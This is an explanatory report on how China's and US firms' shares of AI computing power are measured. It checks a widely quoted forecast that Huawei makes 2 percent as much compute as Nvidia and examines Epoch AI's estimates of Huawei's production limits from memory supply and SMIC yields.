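# China's and US firms' shares of AI computing power, and the growth of compute for leading models

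## What is AI compute, and what can a share of it measure?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence work. Companies use it to train models, run research experiments and answer users' requests. The United States and China hold most of the world's supply, and since 2022 the US government has tried to limit how much China can buy or make. The amount of compute each side has partly determines how well that policy works and how far Chinese developers lag American ones.

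Published estimates of China's position in AI compute run from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compared Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with its American rival Nvidia. It found that Huawei's output of compute could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, a component that leading AI chips need. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast 2 percent for 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the existing stock. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's advanced compute at 15 percent.

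Most of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things. The 1 percent and 2 percent figures compare two companies' production in a single year. The 5 percent figure covers chips, many of them American, that Chinese firms have accumulated over several years. The 5 percent and 15 percent figures do look like conflicting estimates of the same quantity. Differences in date and coverage explain some of the gap, and some of it is probably real disagreement.

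### What an AI chip does

An AI chip does huge amounts of simple arithmetic. A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the total arithmetic a job takes in FLOP, much as drivers measure speed in kilometres per hour and distance in kilometres.

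Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip is rated at 1,000 trillion FLOP per second but averages only 40 percent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. This percentage is called utilisation. Multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, utilisation and the time in seconds gives the model's training compute, about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An AI chip is usually a package holding several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it stores the data and sends it to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies, which few companies can do well. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. A logic die without enough HBM sits idle, so a country can be short of AI chips even when it has plenty of logic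 dies.

Four companies come up constantly in this subject:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs the AI chips that most developers want, but does not manufacture them.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips and has the most advanced production process in the industry.
- Huawei designs the Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.
- SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

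Chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, in formats called FP16, FP8 and FP4. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip do more operations per second. A quoted speed therefore means little without its format, and the choice of format can change how American and Chinese chips compare.

The US export rules deal with this by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, does roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 16,000. At 16 bits it does about half as many operations, so its TPP is still about 16,000.

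The H100 has also become the usual unit for comparing chips. An H100-equivalent is an amount of compute equal to the rated speed of one H100, so a chip with twice its TPP counts as two. Some conversion like this is necessary because chip counts alone can be very misleading. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but less than 4 percent as much compute. Other analysts count in B300-equivalents, based on a newer and faster Nvidia chip. The choice of unit changes the totals but not the percentage shares, provided the analyst converts every chip by the same measure.

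An H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated speed. It leaves out memory, the network between chips and the quality of the software, all of which affect how much of that speed a developer gets. Epoch AI thinks the real performance of Huawei's chips is probably lower than their H100-equivalents suggest, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

### Training and serving

Training a model takes very large numbers of chips working on the same job for weeks or months, and the chips need both fast arithmetic and fast memory. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests.

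Serving a model has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, they produce the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. Decode depends less on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the logic die.

Huawei designed its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, around this distinction. It comes in two versions with the same logic and the same FLOP per second. The one meant for prefill moves 1.6 terabytes per second, probably because it uses a cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. The other uses scarce HBM and moves 4 terabytes per second, so the two perform very differently in decode. A national total in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difference, which makes it a better guide to training capacity than to serving capacity.

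### Four things to count

The production ratio is the compute in the chips one side makes in a year divided by the compute in the chips the other side makes. It is useful to officials who want to know whether limits on chipmaking tools are working, and to Chinese planners who want to do without imports. To calculate it, an analyst must decide which side each chip belongs to. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Counting the 910C as Chinese output is reasonable when estimating what Huawei can sell, but much less so when estimating what China could make alone. The best-known production figures compare Huawei with Nvidia rather than China with the United States, so they leave out the chips that Google designs for itself and those of smaller Chinese firms such as Cambricon.

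A country's ownership share is the part of the existing stock of AI chips that its companies own, including chips bought from abroad and in earlier years. It matters to investors and to anyone who wants to know who decides how the chips are used. Most of the stock belongs to American hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But ownership can be a poor guide to who is building models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers, get almost all their compute from cloud providers, so they would have almost no share in a strict count by owner.

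A country's location share counts the chips on its territory. This matters to governments because a state can regulate the data centres within its borders, supply or cut off their electricity, and seize them in a crisis, whoever owns them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025. China's share is probably similar whether counted by location or by ownership, since McGuire found no evidence, as of late 2025, of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. The two measures differ for the United States because American companies build data centres all over the world.

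The last quantity is access, the compute that a developer can use, whether it owns or rents the chips and whether they are at home or abroad. Access is the most relevant of the four for predicting which models a developer can build. It is also the hardest to measure, because rental contracts are private and smuggling is done in secret.

Even the total compute available to a country's firms can be misleading, since no single developer has all of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Its forecasters argue that what matters is how much compute goes into one project, so a country with less in total could catch up by concentrating what it has.

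### Ratios and shares, output and stock

One side's compute can be stated as a ratio to the other side's or as a share of their combined total. If one side has 10 units and the other has 1, the smaller side has 10 percent of the larger side's amount and about 9 percent of the total. At 2 percent the difference between the two measures is too small to matter, but it grows as the smaller side catches up. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity. China's capacity would then be about 14 percent of the American amount and about 12.5 percent of the combined total.

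A share of the world total is lower still, because other countries own chips too. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has 15 percent of the world's compute and the United States has five times as much, or 75 percent, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else. By this estimate, China's compute is 15 percent of the world total, 17 percent of the two countries' combined total and 20 percent of the American amount.

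Confusing a year's output with the accumulated stock causes larger errors. In an invented example, the US side starts the year with 10 units of compute and the Chinese side with 1. During the year, the US side makes and adds 10 more, and the Chinese side makes and adds 0.2. Chinese production is therefore 2 percent of US production, but the Chinese stock at the end of the year is 6 percent of the US stock (1.2 units against 20). Someone who takes the 2 percent to mean that China has a fiftieth of America's compute is wrong by a factor of three.

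The production ratio does show where the ratio of the stocks is heading. If the production ratio stays at 2 percent while American additions double to 20 units and then 40, the ratio of the stocks falls to 4 percent after the second year and 3 percent after the third. It keeps falling towards 2 percent as long as the pattern lasts and nobody trades.

In practice, people trade. Suppose that in the first year Chinese companies buy 1 of the 10 new American units, and Chinese developers rent 1 unit that an American company keeps in Malaysia. All other chips stay in their owners' home countries, and the owners use them themselves.

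| What the analyst counts (invented numbers) | Chinese side | US side | Ratio | Chinese share of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made during the year | 0.2 | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| Chips owned at the end of the year | 2.2 | 19 | 12% | 10% |
| Chips on home territory | 2.2 | 18 | 12% | 11% |
| Chips that developers can use | 3.2 | 18 | 18% | 15% |

The shares in the table range from 2 to 18 percent, though all describe the same hypothetical year. The spread comes entirely from the one unit bought, the one unit rented, and the older chips each side already had. Purchases and rentals matter so much here because Chinese output is small. At the hypothetical rate, one imported unit equals five years of domestic production.

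### The US export controls

How many chips Chinese companies can buy, make or rent depends heavily on US law. The US has controlled exports of chipmaking tools to China since 2019, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The US began controlling exports of AI chips in October 2022 and tightened those controls in each of the next three years.

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). McGuire writes that, in practice, the chip rules covered anything as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. In December 2024 BIS added HBM and 24 types of chipmaking tool (*Commerce Strengthens Export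 Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

The official reasons are mostly military. In 2022, BIS said that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The December 2024 announcement gave two objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair its domestic chip industry. Officials have also described a broader goal. At a public briefing in October 2022, BIS said its new approach was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

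Which numbers are relevant depends on the goal. Ratios and shares are the natural way to track a lead, because a lead depends on both sides' amounts. They are less useful when the goal is to keep chips from an army, since a weapons programme may need only a small part of even a small national stock.

Since late 2025, the policy has been both loosened and tightened. Until then, sellers of the most advanced chips needed a licence, which the US government would refuse by default. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, a commentary by Pensalwar and colleagues at Yale (2026), President Trump changed this in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a close relative of the H100 with faster memory, to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review, and the government negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue.

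In December 2025 Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips through the cloud, even chips that they could not buy. BIS (2026) announced a rule on such remote access on 15 November 2026, aimed at data centres in third countries, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. Estimates of Chinese access from before the rule took effect reflect looser rules.

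## Where does the figure of 2 percent come from?

The figure comes from a forecast that McGuire published in mid-December 2025, a week after the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. By his account, officials made that decision partly because they thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, which would mean that the export controls were less effective. He tested this idea by estimating how much AI compute the two companies would make each year, and put Huawei's output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

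Those percentages belong to his high case, in which Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expected. His median case has half as many Huawei chips and ends at 1 percent in 2027. The 2 percent that people quote is therefore near the top of what McGuire thought plausible.

### What McGuire assumed

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, high case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
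| Huawei chips, median case | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chip type | Ascend 910C | half 910C, half 950 | Ascend 950 |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.125 million |
| Huawei's compute as a percentage of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire had several estimates of Huawei's 2025 production to work from. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. McGuire's median case uses 400,000 chips, the top of the range of these estimates, and his high case uses 800,000. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 too, so the high case was less extreme than it looked.

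For Nvidia, McGuire started from a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. He took 4.5 million and assumed that production would grow by 50 percent a year, which he considered conservative. He also assumed that Nvidia would release a new chip every year, and that each would account for 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

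The figures for the later years are based on much less evidence. McGuire describes the high-case numbers for Huawei as speculation, and he meant them to be generous.

His article also gives two different figures for 2026. The summary gives 4 percent, but in a later passage Huawei would make "about 5 percent" as much as Nvidia if it made millions of chips in 2026, and "under 3 percent" in the median case. The median case has exactly half as many Huawei chips, so its percentage must be half as large, or 2 percent if the high case is 4 percent. The later passage's figures fit 2025 much better. McGuire's unrounded high-case figure for 2025 is 5.3 percent, according to The Wire China, and half of that is 2.65 percent. He probably labeled the 2025 figures as 2026.

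### Redoing the multiplication

McGuire multiplies the number of chips by each chip's total processing performance (TPP). Readers can check most of this calculation using only published chip ratings.

The Ascend 910C does up to 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, so its TPP is 12,800. The Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion at 8 bits, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, so its TPP is 8,000. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives a TPP of about 15,800 for Nvidia's H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, and 42,667 for an average chip of the newer Blackwell generation.

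Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025, at 12,800 TPP each, come to 10.2 billion TPP. McGuire cites reporting that 80 percent of Nvidia's 2025 chips would be Blackwells and the rest Hoppers, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. That makes 3.6 million chips at 42,667 TPP and 0.9 million at 15,800, or 168 billion TPP in total. Huawei's total is 6.1 percent of Nvidia's, a little above McGuire's 5.3 percent. The two percentages match if the average Blackwell has a TPP of about 50,000. That is quite possible, because the best Blackwell, the B300, has about 60,000, and the average depends on how many B300s Nvidia sold.

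The 2027 figure depends on Nvidia chips that were not on sale when McGuire wrote, but we can check it without their ratings by using another estimate in his article. In a scenario about exports, he calculates that 4.5 million H200s would equal about 3 percent of the compute Nvidia makes in 2027. Those H200s total 71 billion TPP, so Nvidia's total would be about 2,370 billion. Huawei's four million Ascend 950s total 32 billion, or 1.4 percent of that.

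This should round to 1 percent, not 2, but rounding can just about reconcile the two numbers. If the H200s were 3.4 percent of Nvidia's output, Huawei would be at 1.5 percent, and McGuire could have rounded these to 3 and 2. So if both of his percentages are correct, the 2 percent figure is about 1.5 percent before rounding, and it already assumes that Huawei does very well.

The same check works better for 2026. McGuire says three million H200s would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's output that year, which implies a total of 527 billion TPP. Huawei's two million chips, half of each type, come to 20.8 billion TPP, or 3.9 percent of Nvidia's total. This is consistent with the 4 percent in his summary but not with the 5 percent in the later passage.

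### Why the percentage falls while Huawei's output grows

In the high case, Huawei's chip count grows fivefold between 2025 and 2027, but its compute only triples because the Ascend 950 has a lower rating than the 910C it replaces. McGuire suspects that SMIC was struggling to make high-performing chips in volume, and that TSMC had made the dies for most or all of the 910Cs.

Nvidia's chip count grows much more slowly, by a factor of 2.25. But based on the totals above, the average TPP of an Nvidia chip rises from about 37,000 in 2025 to 78,000 in 2026 and 234,000 in 2027. Nvidia's compute therefore grows about fourteenfold, while Huawei's grows threefold.

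| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TPP, Huawei chip | 12,800 | 10,400 | 8,000 |
| Average TPP, Nvidia chip | 37,000 | 78,000 | 234,000 |
| Huawei total, high case (billion TPP) | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| Nvidia total (billion TPP) | 168 | 527 | 2,370 |
| Recalculated ratio | 6.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |

The drop after 2026 comes entirely from Nvidia's new designs. If Nvidia made 10.125 million chips in 2027 but their average rating stayed at its 2026 level, Huawei would still be at 4 percent. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends mostly on Nvidia's new chips arriving on time and in volume.

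That assumption looks reasonable but not certain. Epoch AI notes recent reports that the densest racks for Rubin Ultra, the top chip on Nvidia's 2027 roadmap, have been delayed to 2028. A delay to Rubin Ultra alone would raise the ratio only slightly, because McGuire assumes each new chip makes up just 20 percent of production in its first year. Problems with the ordinary Rubin, which enters production in 2026 and makes up 80 percent of his 2027 total, would raise the ratio much more.

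Huawei would have to produce vastly more chips to make a similar difference. McGuire writes that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By the totals above, 80 million Ascend 950s would reach about 27 percent.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

Seven weeks before McGuire's article, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a similar estimate for 2026. It put Huawei's production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents and total US production at 6.89 million, so Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much as all American chip companies combined.

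The estimate of the US total is based on revenue instead of chip counts. It divides a projection of Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2026, $154.7 billion, by estimated prices, which gives 2.31 million B300-equivalents for 2025. For 2026 it assumes that the world's stock of Nvidia chips will grow 2.3 times, which requires 4.34 million more. To include other American companies, it divides Nvidia's output by 0.63, because nearly all US AI chips go through the same TSMC process for joining logic and memory in one package, and Nvidia uses 63 percent of that process's capacity.

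The Huawei range comes from only two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half in 2026, from 146,000 B300-equivalents to 62,000, because of manufacturing bottlenecks. Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. The Institute for Progress converted both forecasts into B300-equivalents by TPP. The forecasts disagree on whether output would rise or fall, so the true figure could easily lie outside the range.

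The same Huawei numbers are between 1.4 and 3.7 percent of Nvidia's alone. McGuire's figures for 2026 are 2 percent in the median case and 4 percent in the high case, so the two sources seem to agree well.

The two sources' ratios are close partly by luck. McGuire's article implies a 2026 Nvidia total of about 8.8 million B300-equivalents, twice the Institute for Progress figure, and Epoch AI's later estimate falls between them. McGuire's estimates of Huawei's production are also higher, at about 170,000 B300-equivalents in the median case and 350,000 in the high case, which keeps the ratios close. The two sources also aren't independent, because both rely on SemiAnalysis and the Commerce Department for Huawei's 2025 production. They are better evidence for the rough size of the ratio than for either company's output.

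### Do the authors' interests matter?

McGuire and the Institute for Progress both want strict export controls. According to The Wire China, McGuire is a former national security official who helped design the controls. The subtitle of his article says they should remain. The Institute for Progress wrote its report to argue against selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. It also recommends tighter limits on chipmaking tools and memory.

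Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it wants to sell chips in China. In a 2025 report to the US government, which The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile and growing production gave it the flexibility to meet world demand for AI chips. Nvidia relied on outside estimates and put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million chips. If all of them were 910Cs, they would come to 6.6 percent of Nvidia's compute on McGuire's figures, compared with 5.3 percent in his high case.

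The White House also seems to have expected more from Huawei than McGuire did. The House Select Committee on China (2025), whose chairman opposed the H200 sales, quoted a news report that officials had considered estimates of "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Three million would be about 7 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

The most alarming production estimates in this debate raise the ratio to about 7 percent. The two camps disagree more about what to compare than about how many chips Huawei makes. Nvidia's report compared chip counts without accounting for the difference in performance. Officials also gave weight to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that outperforms a comparable Nvidia system but uses more than five times as many chips. It is impressive engineering, but when chips are scarce, one system's performance is weak evidence of a country's total compute.

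### How two companies became two countries

Some accounts of the forecast stated what it compared and what it assumed. TrendForce's *U.S. Council*, a news summary from December 2025, gave the 5, 4 and 2 percent figures as Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's under highly optimistic assumptions.

The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's AI chip capabilities still pale in comparison to American silicon* altered McGuire's claim when it reported that Huawei's total AI compute capacity would be 2 percent of Nvidia's "through the second half of the decade". McGuire gave 2 percent for 2027 only, and he was counting the chips made in that year, whereas "capacity" suggests the accumulated stock.

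Other writers compared countries instead of companies. In December 2025, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment cited public estimates that, adjusted for performance, US firms would make at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese producers in 2025 and at least fifty times as many in 2026. At fifty times, Chinese output would be 2 percent of US output, but this estimate is for 2026 and covers every producer in both countries.

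The Institute for Progress made the same change in its own work. Its October report gave 1 to 2 percent for Huawei alone, but in December its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gave the same range for China's total output. Yet the October report had also said that other Chinese designers made half as much compute as Huawei. Including them would have raised the range to roughly 1.3 to 3.5 percent.

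Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, then told a Senate committee that Huawei would probably make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. This matches the source, though it compares one Chinese company with a whole country. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, was asking senators to pass several bills that would tighten the controls. Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, had used another part of McGuire's article before a House committee in January, while urging Congress to reverse the H200 decision. He quoted the finding that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. These ratios compare single chips, so they don't conflict with a fiftyfold difference in total output.

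Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for US and Chinese AI, repeated McGuire's figures in May 2026. It says that Huawei will produce just 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It names both companies correctly and adds that Google and Amazon are increasing production of their own chips. It leaves out that these are McGuire's high-case figures, and it doesn't mention the other Chinese chipmakers, whose output would partly offset that of Google and Amazon. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the tighter controls it asks for, because they would slow its Chinese competitors.

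The 2 percent figure compares two separate sets of chips, and Huawei's go mostly to Chinese customers. Short forms such as "China makes 2 percent of US firms' compute" can be misread to mean that China supplies 2 percent of the compute that American companies use.

Chinese developers also use imported and rented chips, so it is another misreading to conclude that they have only 2 percent as much compute as American developers. Anthropic's paper also cites an estimate that the United States would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Even then, China would have about 9 percent of the American amount, several times the 2 percent ratio for production.

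### A ratio for the two countries

A true China-to-US production ratio must also include the other Chinese and American chipmakers. Analysts usually assign each chip to the country of the company that designed it.

In an appendix, McGuire also considered Google and the Chinese company Cambricon. He estimated that Google would make about three million AI chips in 2025, which together would have 34 percent as much compute as Nvidia's. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, which would have 12 percent as much compute as Huawei's high-case output for 2025. Including both companies lowers his 2025 figure from 5.3 percent to 4.4 percent. He concluded that a fuller count would probably show an even larger American lead.

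That conclusion depends on how much the smaller Chinese makers produce, and other sources suggest it is more than Cambricon's 12 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips. If this refers to 2025 and Huawei made 800,000 of them, the others made about 850,000. If those were all as powerful as Cambricon's best chip, which has a TPP of roughly 4,000, they would add 33 percent to Huawei's compute. The investment firm Bernstein, which the Institute for Progress cites, puts the addition at 50 percent.

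Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipment estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The total for the four American companies is 4.38 million. These numbers are rough because most of the companies don't disclose how many chips they sell, as Epoch AI points out in the methodology for its own sales dataset.

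| Assumed output of other Chinese makers | Chinese total, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | As a percentage of the US total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132,000 | 3.0% |
| 12% of Huawei's (Cambricon only) | 148,000 | 3.4% |
| 33% of Huawei's | 176,000 | 4.0% |
| 50% of Huawei's (Bernstein) | 198,000 | 4.5% |

Huawei's output in the same quarter is also 4.5 percent of Nvidia's alone. Including the other companies barely changes the ratio, because the other American companies add 48 percent to Nvidia's output and, on Bernstein's estimate, the other Chinese makers add 50 percent to Huawei's. The two ratios are also close in the Institute for Progress data for 2026. Based on the average of its two forecasts for Huawei, the company makes 2.6 percent as much as Nvidia, and China makes 2.4 percent as much as the United States.

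Replacing "Huawei and Nvidia" with "China and the United States" is therefore careless, but it does not distort the figure much. At worst, if Cambricon were the only other Chinese maker that mattered, the substitution would overstate China's position by about a third.

McGuire's high case for 2027 is 2 percent as published and about 1.4 percent when recalculated. If the smaller companies on each side keep the same weight as at the end of 2025, the ratio for the two countries would be between about 1 and 2 percent. Their weight may well change, since Google, Amazon and several of Huawei's Chinese rivals are expanding quickly.

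## How much AI compute can China manufacture, and what limits it?

The most detailed estimate of Chinese production is Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The gap in compute is much larger because the average Ascend has about a seventh of the rated speed of the average Nvidia chip. Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce 3.8 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the edges of the uncertainty ranges, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much.

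To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs logic dies, memory and a factory that can package them together. The scarcest of these limits how many chips it can make. In 2026 that is memory, so Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source.

### Where the memory comes from

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Percentage of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
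| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.6% |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 348,000 | 1.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |

The chip counts come from Epoch AI. The other columns are calculated from the chips' published ratings, about 0.5 H100-equivalents for either version of the 950 and 0.8 for the older 910C. The chips add up to 888,000 H100-equivalents, within 1 percent of Epoch AI's total.

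Without foreign memory, China could make roughly the chips in the table's first and third rows, which come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. Most of that depends on the 950PR, the version of the 950 meant for processing prompts, and Epoch AI has only indirect evidence that this chip doesn't use HBM. Its bandwidth is low, and in a purported photograph the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, could supply enough of the slower memory the chip appears to use.

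The 910C figure relies on HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls on it took effect. They bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of them, or about 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 needed about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 350,000 chips, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

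Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved some of the stockpile for 2026. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It based the estimate on unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and an assumed price per gigabyte.

### SMIC's process and yields

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new logic dies, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on silicon. It therefore prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at 5 to 7 nanometre-class processes until at least 2030. The nanometre figures no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared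 with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

SMIC also discards many of its dies. Factories print dies on silicon wafers, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects are spread evenly, the yield, or fraction of good dies, is about e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Yield therefore falls exponentially as die area increases. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 percent on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12 percent on an 800-square-millimetre die.

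This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has less logic silicon than the chip it replaces, the 910C. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller dies would raise yield from 18 percent to 35 percent. More of them also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give more than three times as many good dies. A 950 has only about 60 percent of a 910C's rated compute, but Huawei would still get roughly twice as much compute from each wafer.

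Low yields make Huawei's chips expensive, but SMIC seems to have enough wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. At a yield of 35 percent, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 2,900 wafers a month, or 5 to 6 percent of that capacity. At half that yield, they would need twice as many wafers, still well within the estimated capacity.

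Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and that its production in 2024 and 2025 depended on them. In September 2025, they expected this stock to run out within nine months and SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace it.

### The HBM shortage

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every logic die it could get. They expected it to make about 300,000 without foreign HBM.

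Huawei has relied on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of which was shipped to China just before US export controls took full effect. The US government announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, by one estimate, Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese firms accumulated. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese-made HBM, smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory.

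CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that it was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent by 2028, because other Chinese chip designers want it too. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much and sells all of it to Huawei.

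This calculation depends heavily on two timing assumptions. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures as the rate at the end of each year, and it allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore contain memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's production grew steadily, it started an average of 7,000 to 9,000 HBM wafers a month over that period, rather than 30,000. Epoch AI says the two assumptions together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. If they are too pessimistic, that output could be closer to 2 percent of Nvidia's than to the 0.5 percent in the table.

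SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 looks wrong so far. Patel and colleagues wrote that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 alone, according to the market research firm IDC.

They were probably about right about the supply of Chinese HBM, the part of the problem they studied most closely. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000. But they seem to have underestimated how much Huawei could do without HBM. They mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Less than a month after their article, Huawei announced the 950PR, which is meant for prefill and can use slower memory. The 950PR makes up half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

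### Why the gap stays so large through 2028

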